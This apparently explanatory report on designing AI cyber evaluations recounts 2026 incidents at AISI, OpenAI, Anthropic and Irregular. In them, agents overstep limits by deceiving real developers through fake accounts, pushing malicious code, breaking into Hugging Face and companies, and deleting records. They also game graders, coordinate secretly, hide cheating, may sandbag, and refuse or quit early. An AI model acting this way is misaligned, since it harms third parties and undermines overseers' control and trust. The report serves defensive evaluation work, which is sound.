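Evaluators have paid more attention to cheating than to errors that make scores too low, although these can be larger. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks on a benchmark with OpenAI's standard safety filters off, but none with them on. The filters stopped the model before its first tool call in 88.2 percent of cases, and it made no progress towards an attack in the rest.

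Even with the filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused 23. GLM-5.1 solved only 4 tasks, but it might have solved more if it had not refused so many. Other models gave up early. Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts show that it often decided the flaw could not be exploited and stopped. It solved 7 tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Faulty tools also lower scores. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both tool faults and refusals in a review of 6,390 test transcripts.

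Refusals are worth counting separately from failed attempts, because different readers need different totals. *CWE-bench* scores refusals as failures, which suits someone choosing an agent. Someone assessing risk needs to know what the model could do if it didn't refuse, and can't work that out from a single combined total.

A time limit affects some models more than others. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24 percent of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36 percent. With six hours, Opus 4.6 solved almost no new tasks after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new ones well past two hours. A short limit therefore understates the gap between the stronger model and the weaker one.

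### Tasks that nobody has solved

Wang and colleagues don't have a working attack for every task in ExploitGym, because attacks are so difficult to develop, and they acknowledge that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. As a result, nobody knows the highest achievable score, although the tasks without a working attack also have no solution that could leak into training data.

OpenAI looked into this after its own ExploitGym tests went wrong in July 2026. Over many attempts, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model. If all of those are impossible, Mythos Preview's score on the remaining tasks is 22.4 percent (157 of 700) instead of 17.5 percent (157 of 898).

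A task that no one has solved may still be solvable, but more failed attempts are stronger evidence that it isn't. An agent with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 12 percent chance of failing 20 attempts in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12) and about a 0.5 percent chance of failing 50. If its chance of success is 1 percent, 50 straight failures are more likely than not. Repeated runs can therefore help identify tasks that are probably broken, but they can't distinguish an impossible task from an extremely hard one.

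Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, relay a higher estimate from the benchmark's creators, that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks (roughly 270 to 360) cannot be solved through the intended flaw. The gap probably arises because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the judge that checks the agent's route, so an agent could get a correct answer to one of these tasks by some other means.

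The unsolved tasks also seem to have affected how the agents behaved. During the July tests, agents that were supposed to work in isolation improvised a shared message board, and some later broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

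This is strong evidence of an association, and the agents' reasoning suggests a plausible mechanism. Wijk and colleagues read that reasoning and describe agents that concluded their task was impossible, then searched widely for a way to trick the grader. Similarly, at AISI, a configuration mistake made a task unsolvable, and the model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert.

An impossible task may not be enough to push an agent out of bounds. About 1,200 agents used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, several thousand agents had an unsolved one, and most of them never used the board. The effect of difficulty is also hard to separate from that of time, because agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part, and an agent that can't solve its task keeps working after others have finished. The model matters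 too. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a single, unusually persistent research model, whereas Opus 4.7 often stopped when it thought a flaw was unusable.

The setup may matter most. After the incident, OpenAI found that using the harness and standing instructions from its public product could reduce how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tests by more than a hundredfold. Removing impossible tasks would probably have prevented much of the trouble in July, but it would not make a badly contained test safe, because an agent can also mistake a solvable task for an impossible one.

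### What a tester can check

A reference solution is the most direct protection against broken tasks. *CWE-bench* accepts a task only if a reference repair passes and the unrepaired program fails, which rules out impossible tasks and graders that pass everything. This takes much more work for attack tasks, since someone has to build the attack first. A tester who can't do that can at least report the unsolved tasks separately.

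Held-out tasks, which the tester keeps private, protect against answers that agents could memorise or look up, but not against a flag left in a configuration file or a grader that accepts an overloaded server. To catch those problems, someone has to review the transcripts of what the agents did, which is the first of the three practices that Hamin and Edelman recommend.

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each reviewer gets a list of the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because a person can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases a reviewer misses. CAISI also combines the verdicts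 of several reviewers. The reviewers became much more reliable at spotting shortcuts once they had the intended solution to compare with.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. In AISI's tests, models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

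The second practice is to close loopholes and state the rules clearly. CAISI found that its own rules had been unclear. It had never told agents not to look up Cybench answers online. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any further information about the flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. CAISI's new rules allow the download but forbid looking up analyses of the flaw, and they state that causing the right effect by another method will count as a failure. CAISI advises other testers to enforce their rules by discarding runs that break them or having an AI judge mark those runs as failures. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms in the transcript review.

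The third practice is to standardise what agents may use and do on each benchmark. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing ordinary software bugs, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI learned of the difference only by reading transcripts the others had published, because the benchmark's documentation did not specify a preferred setup. Two scores for the same model on the same benchmark might therefore come from runs with different rules.

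Repeating runs takes more computation but separates skill from luck. Wang and colleagues made one attempt at each ExploitGym task and note that more attempts might raise the scores. Repetition doesn't correct a systematic error, however, because an agent that uses the same loophole in every run can score consistently without having the intended skill.

### When the model recognises the test

These checks cover only what happened during the test. Whether the model would act the same way outside it depends partly on whether the model can tell a test from real use.

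*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to decide whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, drawing on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

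The wording of the question made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 classified at least 95 percent of the Cybench transcripts as tests with one wording, but only 60 percent with another. Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one without being asked. The upper bound assumes that the models answered honestly, which the study did not check. The study also did not measure whether recognising a test changes how models behave.

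The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two other studies from 2026. Knecht and colleagues found that stating that they are being tested has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. Nayan and colleagues treat spotting a test, acting on that knowledge and controlling it as three distinct skills, and found that a model can be strong in one and weak in another. A high recognition score is therefore a reason for caution about a test result, but it does not show that the result is wrong.

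When an agent may have recognised a test, how cautiously to interpret its score depends on what the test measures. If its patch stops the attacks on a file server and keeps the server running, the agent can repair that flaw, even if it knew it was being tested, but it might not work as carefully for a customer. A failure is weaker evidence about the agent's ability, because an agent that recognises a test could underperform on purpose. *CWE-bench* makes recognition less likely by checking that its instructions read like real requests, but a capture-the-flag challenge is hard to disguise.

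Whether a model recognises a test matters most when the tester wants to know how it will behave, for example whether it will respect the test's limits. A model might follow the rules because it has noticed that someone is watching. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends, because the model appeared to recognise the test. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly because it has concluded that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. That conclusion is false if the simulation is connected to a real network.

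## Setting the scope and the permissions of a test

The scope of a test is the set of systems and actions that the tester authorises. An agent can usually access and do more than this. For example, the sandbox might contain an administrator password that its builder forgot to remove, and an agent that finds the password could log in and switch off the grading program without permission. Much of the work of designing a test is matching what the agent can do to the scope.

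If an agent can reach systems outside the scope of a test, only its own restraint keeps it away from them. If the task requires something outside the scope, the agent has no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI describes a training task with both faults. An agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, and used them to change the time. It earned a reward for this, which can make a model more likely to do similar things later.

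### What human testers agree in writing

Companies have long paid penetration testers, people who try to break into a client's systems to find weak points. Before testing starts, the two sides agree on a document called the rules of engagement. For the file server, it would give the server's address and the dates of the test, and put everything else off limits, including other machines on the same network. It would also specify whether the testers may deceive staff or risk knocking the server offline, what they should do with private documents they find, and who to call if something breaks.

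A test needs the owner's signature because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in Britain, the United States and many other countries. A client can give permission only for systems it controls. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, many security veterans remarked wryly that if they had run tests this way, they would be facing lawsuits at best and awaiting trial at worst.

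An agent gets its rules from its prompt, the written instructions for the task. Gaps in those rules do less harm when the tester is human, because a human tester knows the law, wants to keep the job and can phone the client to ask. An agent's safety training might fill the gaps in a similar way, and the UK's AISI relied on it to do so in July 2026.

### The AISI incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, an existing one and a harder new one. The agents were prompted to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt identified the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI intended the agents to attack only the range, but it had given them open internet access so that they could download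 tools, and the prompt did not specify what else they were allowed to do online.

In 10 of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned. AISI counted 19 such actions and published enough detail to break them down by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
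| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

As AISI notes, the overwhelming majority of all runs went as intended, but Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one in five of its runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the public internet for words connected with its task and found an open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. The project had nothing to do with the test, but because of a coincidental match, the agent concluded that taking it over would get it into the range. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent then submitted a change containing malicious code, used a second false identity to vouch for it, and sent deceptive emails to two developers.

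Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malicious code and warned the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The agent denied the accusation, altered its earlier work to make it look harmless and kept pressing for approval. Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt himself when both of the agent's accounts argued against him, and that he did not know they belonged to an AI. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer refused the change.

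AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) published extracts from AISI's technical report, which show that an outsider who had become suspicious tried some of the agent's code in an isolated environment, and that the agent briefly had access to that environment.

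AISI does not know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the agent considered it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", though it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI calls the evidence mixed and warns that a few events under unusual conditions cannot show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for anything similar.

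### Why it happened

AISI's explanation starts with the agent's persistence. The agent kept looking for a way to solve the range, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people, which nobody had instructed it to do.

A mistake in the prompts made this worse. Some agents on the new range received the instructions for the old one, which led them to believe that no solution existed within the scope. But AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the behavior, since some agents with the right instructions also went out of scope.

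The other causes were AISI's own choices. It had switched off the cyber classifiers, and nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to take care around real humans. AISI had not thought these instructions necessary, partly because the models still had their safety training.

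The differences between models suggest that the setup was not the only cause. All seven had open internet access, but five did nothing that AISI counted as unsanctioned. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group of models that misbehaved in 6 percent of runs would have about a 7 percent chance of completing 44 runs without an incident. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in later tests, too, both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, though they disagree about why newer models behaved better.

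### What the tester has to decide

After the incident, OpenAI listed what it wants to settle with outside evaluators before a high-risk test, including the scope, any request for internet access or reduced safeguards, the handling of credentials, and the conditions for stopping. The security firm Irregular also plans to document the setup and assumptions of each test with its customers. Much of this corresponds to the rules of engagement for a test run by people, but agents misread such rules in ways that people don't.

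The tester first has to define which systems are in scope. If the agent can reach the internet, a list of forbidden systems will always be incomplete, so it is safer to list the permitted ones and rule out everything else. The list should also give addresses. In one of Irregular's tests, the name of a fictional target company matched a real domain. Irregular had given the agents both the name and the simulated target's internal addresses, and in most runs they stayed inside the simulation, but in a few they targeted the real domain. Checking the name once is not enough, because someone could register it as a domain later.

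Anything the prompt states about the environment also has to be true. Irregular's agents were told they had no internet access, but they did. An agent that believes this has good reason to treat every system it can reach as part of the simulation, so the false statement may have been worse than saying nothing about access.

A tool can allow more than the tester intended. AISI's prompt listed the available tools and where to install additional software, so downloading was clearly allowed. The tester presumably did not foresee that the agent would use the same connection to open accounts and write to strangers. The instructions should therefore state what each tool is for, and where possible the tool should do only that. If agents need to download software, testers can give them a tool that downloads from approved sources and cannot post anything.

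Permissions for credentials are harder to set, because using a stolen password is part of the skill that many of these tests measure. An agent should normally try a password it finds inside the range, but leave alone one it finds on the public internet. GPT-5.6 Sol did not make this distinction, and one of its two unsanctioned actions involved a GitHub access credential that another developer's agent had left in public. The instructions need to say explicitly that permission to use a password depends on where it works.

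The credentials a tester gives agents also matter. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used it to leave each other messages, and did not need to exploit any flaw to do so. Giving each run its own login, without write access to shared storage, would have made that much harder. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work in early July, but within days agents found another way to leave messages.

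A test needs a separate rule for dealings with people outside it. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which points out that social engineering (deceiving people to gain access) is a recognised part of security work. An agent told to act as an expert could therefore assume it is allowed. A human tester's client can allow its own staff to be deceived, but it cannot consent for anyone else. When a range has no simulated staff, the tester loses nothing by banning contact with people, since anyone the agent could deceive must be outside the test.

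Whether to switch off safeguards should depend on the test's other permissions. Either a classifier or a closed network might have stopped the agent that attacked the open-source project, but AISI had removed both in the same test.

Time and computing limits also affect how far an agent strays. The timeline of AISI's most serious run covers 34.5 hours, while *CWE-bench* stops each attempt after one hour. The OpenAI agents most likely to join the message board in July were those with the largest reasoning budgets, which were far larger than the company's customers can use. However, short limits make the strongest models look less capable than they are. One compromise is to grant time in stages and have someone read the transcript before each extension.

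### When the agent finds no permitted route

A human tester who can't get into a system reports that, which is usually good news for the client. Agents seldom have the option of reporting failure. A reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes AISI's standing instructions, which urged agents not to give up if their first approach failed and to try other methods and tools. That is sensible advice for a solvable task, but some of AISI's agents wrongly believed the task had no solution within the scope. They had been told to keep trying and could use an open internet connection to do so.

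The problem also occurs outside security tasks. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open, because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After long reasoning, the agent tried and failed to get online by breaking into one of the few services it could reach.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the lack of a safe way out of a broken or impossible task as a main cause of the July break-in. OpenAI is now training its agents with graders that reward asking for clarification or stopping safely in such cases. A test has to offer the same options and score them above failure. If stopping and failing both score zero, an agent pursuing a high score loses nothing by trying something forbidden.

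The risk is that agents will stop too soon, as Claude Opus 4.7 often did on ExploitGym. A tester can limit the effect by recording "no permitted route" as a separate result and including some tasks with known answers, so that stopping counts as a failure if the task has a reference solution and as correct if the tester deliberately made the task impossible.

### How far instructions help

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside the permitted scope while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI's research models normally receive a short, generic system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every task). In preliminary experiments, the rate of attempts fell to less than 1 percent of the baseline when OpenAI instead used the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds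 and avoid harmful actions. ChatGPT's harness and system prompt had a similar effect.

This is a very large effect for a change that needs no new training. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so it is less clear what produced the effect. OpenAI also writes that the rate "can drop" this far, which may describe a favourable case rather than the average. Even a much smaller effect would justify writing the rules down.

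The remaining attempts matter because testers run so many agents. Suppose that one run in 100 attacks outside infrastructure when the agent has only a generic prompt. In 10,000 runs, that makes about 100 attacks. A hundredfold reduction leaves about one, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. One can be enough. In July, agents that found a way out or a working password shared it on the message board, and others used it.

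Instructions also fail when the agent is wrong about the facts. An agent that intends to attack only the systems in the test can still attack a stranger's website if it believes the website is in the test. This seems to have happened at Irregular, and perhaps with the open-source project too. A clearer rule would not have corrected the mistake, but a rule to stop and ask when in doubt might have.

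Some agents doubted that they had permission but carried on. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding the solution. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until a different agent posted on a message board telling it to go, with a six-minute deadline, and it took this as authorisation. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. An agent's rules should therefore state who can widen the scope, and that nothing the agent reads during the test counts as permission.

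No list of rules can cover every case, as Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, argued after reading AISI's prompt. In his view, the agents went well beyond the assignment but broke no explicit prohibition, like a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. He told Inside AI Policy that better wording might prevent one particular deception but not all of them, because current systems don't understand context well enough. The prompt had no rule against deceiving strangers, but a human tester with the same prompt would have known not to, and AISI had expected the models to have learned this in training.

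Experts disagree about how much to expect from training. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, is more worried that models from several developers behave this way even though the developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. Either view is a reason not to depend on the agent's restraint. AISI also now holds that good containment should not rely on a model choosing to respect its boundaries.

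Containment can fail too, as it did at OpenAI when agents found previously unknown flaws in software the sandbox depended on. Instructions help by reducing the number of escape attempts the sandbox has to withstand.

### Full capability or narrow permissions

The argument for broad permissions is that real attackers have no rules of engagement. If a tester forbids a method an attacker would use, the score will understate the danger, and the developer may release a model with safeguards that are too weak. Irregular makes this argument for controlled internet access, since attackers rely on the internet. Warnings in the prompt could also lower the score if they make an agent hesitate over attacks the tester wants to see. Schneier, despite his criticism, calls refusing to test "the stupidest thing to do", because criminals will find out anyway what the models can do.

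AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models solved it in every completed run by finding routes that AISI had not put there. A tester who allowed only a fixed set of methods could have missed these solutions.

The first reason to keep permissions narrow is that a test can affect people outside it who never agreed to take part. The open-source maintainer and the student spent their own time defending a real project against a government institute's experiment. The developer and the evaluator cannot consent on their behalf, however valuable the results are.

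The wider permissions also seem to have added little to the measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions were not necessary to complete the range. The reader who quoted AISI's instructions also notes that Mythos 5 never captured the flag in a run where it went out of bounds. At OpenAI, most of the agents involved had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face, in some cases for days, because they thought the grader would also check their method. The grader did not, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

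Testers can avoid most of the conflict by setting separate rules for methods and targets. An agent can be allowed to use any method inside the range, including destructive ones, but forbidden to do anything outside it. The score then still reflects what the agent can do to a network. The conflict remains for methods that only work with outside resources, such as tools and information from the live internet, and for deception of real people, which no evaluator can ethically test on strangers.

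AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around 1 October 2026, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Internet access used to be the default on these ranges but now needs a specific justification. AISI also promised to check that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. That check cannot work in the usual way on a range like Zero Energy, which has no intended route. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt there, and an agent in that position still needs a permitted way to stop.

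## Deciding how much network access a test gets

A properly closed network keeps an agent from reaching outside systems whatever the agent believes or decides, whereas a rule in the prompt works only if the agent follows it. Testers have four main options: no internet connection, local copies of the software that agents need, an allowlist of permitted outside destinations, or the open internet. Options later in this list allow more kinds of task but also let the agent reach more third parties.

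### What each option allows and exposes

Most defensive tasks need no internet connection. An agent that repairs the file server needs the code and the project's own tests, and one that investigates a break-in needs the disk copy and the alerts. The tester can put all of this in the sandbox beforehand. A sandbox without internet access can still contain a network, which the practice machines in a cyber range need to reach each other. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the sandbox also needs a connection to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a default for cyber evaluations in which the only outside connection leads to the model, and the access keys for the model stay outside the sandbox.

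Working offline is slightly unrealistic, because a programmer fixing a flaw would normally look things up. But it also stops the agent from looking up the published fix. The remaining risk is that the sandbox itself may have flaws, as OpenAI learned in July 2026.

Agents can't finish some tasks unless they can install extra software. The tester can keep copies of common packages on a server inside the test environment, so that the agent chooses and installs tools much as it would elsewhere. But the tester has to guess which packages the agent will try to install, and an agent that fails for lack of a tool gets a low score that is a poor measure of its skill. Agents can also misuse the server, as OpenAI's agents did when they left each other messages through a package service.

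An allowlist suits tasks that need a specific live resource, such as the newest version of a library. But a single permitted site can also hold material the task doesn't need. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, tested the open-weight model Kimi with benchmark software from AISI. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, the firm's allowlist, written for package maintenance, blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable, and GitHub also hosted the benchmark. The model downloaded the benchmark's files and read the answer key instead of solving the task. Nobody outside the test was harmed, but the result didn't measure the model's skill.

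Open internet access suits tests of what an attacker could do from start to finish, including finding tools and researching the target. But it exposes every connected system, and the owners of those systems have not agreed to be part of the test. It can also link runs that the tester believes are separate. During its July 2026 tests, AISI found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so their runs no longer measured what one agent could do alone.

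### How METR's platform controls access

*Isolation Levels*, part of METR's documentation for its evaluation platform, Hawk, describes two settings, standard and strict. Under both, a sandbox starts with no internet access and cannot reach other evaluations. Under standard, the files that define a task can allow internet access, up to the whole internet. Under strict, only the tester who sets up the batch of runs can allow it.

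This matters most when a tester runs somebody else's benchmark. Suppose whoever wrote the file server task needed to download a library and left a line in the task's files that switches the internet on. At standard, the task runs with full access, and the tester may never notice. At strict, Hawk won't start the task if the tester has allowed no access, and the error message shows which setting caused the problem. The tester then has to decide whether the task needs the connection.

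METR recommends strict for every evaluation that can run that way. However, a tester who chooses nothing gets standard, unless the operator of that copy of Hawk has changed the default. Under standard, network access starts closed, but keeping it closed is up to the task's author. METR is firmer about security tests, for which its *Sandbox Network Isolation* requires that the agent reach neither the public internet nor the surrounding infrastructure unless the tester has explicitly put them in scope.

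Strict also normally puts a barrier between the sandbox and the core of the operating system, the kernel. An ordinary container shares the kernel with everything else on the same machine, so an agent that took over the kernel would control the whole machine. Tasks that need a graphics processor are an exception, because none of the barriers can give the sandbox access to one. The tester can still allow such a task to run without the barrier, and METR suggests compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring or human approval of the agent's actions.

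At the strict setting, an allowlist must name each destination exactly, and patterns that cover multiple addresses don't work. On many set-ups, a proxy outside the sandbox accepts only read requests, so an agent can download a project from GitHub but cannot upload a change to one. On some of Hawk's other network types, the allowlist restricts only the destination, and METR warns that it does not stop an agent from sending data to a permitted host, for example by uploading it to a package index. Identical allowlists can therefore carry quite different risks, depending on what enforces them.

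Allowlists can also lower scores without anyone noticing. Hawk replaces the task's allowlist with the tester's and gives no error if the tester's list leaves out entries from the task's. The omission appears only as failed connections during the run, so a reader who sees just the final score could attribute the lower score to a lack of ability.

A closed sandbox doesn't block every tool a model can use. Some developers run web search or code execution on their own servers, and a model can use these tools without sending any traffic through the sandbox. METR advises testers to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access, and to leave it off in high-risk tests unless the test is about that tool. Operators of Hawk can have these requests rejected at the "strict" level. The rejection message omits the name of the setting that would allow them, because the model under test may read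 the message.

As METR puts it, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." An agent in a perfectly sealed sandbox can still tamper with the grading program if the tester has left it within reach, or destroy part of a practice network it was told to leave alone. An agent allowed to connect to a package registry can use the same connection to download a library or to try to publish something harmful. For high-risk runs, METR therefore recommends that a person also review the agent's tool calls as they happen and be able to end the run.

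### The open connection at Irregular

In the Irregular incidents, Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says neither company knew about it until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in late July 2026. Among the 141,006 runs it reviewed, Anthropic found six (about 1 in 23,500) in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

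Four of the six runs used the same scenario, in which the model helps a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Irregular had invented the company's name. It normally checks that such names don't belong to anyone, but the check missed that this one matched a real, little-known domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records.

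In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. In the sixth run, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other systems and broke into one company's application.

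In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a seventh run that its first review had missed. In that run, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. This is further evidence for giving agents a permitted way to stop. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

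OpenAI and Meta had their own cases in Irregular's environments. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models, which had also been told they had no internet access, had reached the public internet. In one test, a model exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials for the same site. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data.

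Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service, much as other developers' models had in the cases already made public. Reuters also cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal environment. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that this was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed and that it did not involve a sandbox escape.

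The US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) did not draw that distinction in a letter to Meta two days later. She wrote about models' "successful efforts" to gain unauthorised internet access from several sandboxes, but the models at Irregular did not need to break out, because a path was already open. Her main complaint, that misconfigurations are unacceptable when the stakes are this high, applies just as well to an open path. She asked Meta which standards governed the isolation of such a test and whether the testers had followed them.

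Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic says the three incidents disclosed in July came from three different scenarios. The matching name explains only the Opus 4.7 runs, whereas all three incidents involved the open connection. Since Irregular tests models for several developers, one such mistake could produce incidents at three companies.

Irregular also points out that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Even at a rate that low, a firm that runs thousands of simulations before a release can face a substantial chance of an incident. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, 5,000 runs would have about a 39 percent chance of producing at least one. An average over all scenarios also understates the danger of the faulty ones.

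### What the models did when the targets looked real

Three Claude models that had been told they were offline responded differently when they saw clear signs of the real internet, although an agent might be expected to stop at that point.

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Anthropic later assessed that it had assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the network could reach it. Mythos 5 noticed early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet it saw was simulated. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet, and attacked. It stopped when it later realised that its victim was real.

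In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' reasoning. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed what they were told. It also saw a hopeful pattern, since the newest model was the one that stopped. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thinks that the models read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

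The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the results of its tool calls, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 followed only about 1 percent of its actions with a clear statement that the systems were real. The model could recognise the real internet but seldom did so while working on the task.

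Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it strengthened the signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. Its behaviour did not clearly change, and it still acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45 percent of them. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of replays.

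These replays begin in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, and another AI model graded the results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the comparison between conditions. That comparison suggests that realistic details do little to warn an agent that its target is real. Anthropic acknowledges that good cyber ranges are full of such details, so an agent has a reason to treat a real company as a simulated one, and making ranges more realistic worsens this problem.

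Reminders of the rules worked better, but their effect faded quickly. When Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays if the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns since. The incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a great deal of later activity could weaken the effect of a single sentence at the start.

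The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays of that run. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that stating the scope explicitly could have helped.

Irregular maintains that the case of the matching name shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the website's security was so weak that most leading models could have broken in. That is a fair point about capability, but it doesn't address Anthropic's finding about behaviour, which concerns whether the models should have attacked at all. The two companies agree on the immediate cause, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in an environment properly cut off from the internet.

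### Checks before each run

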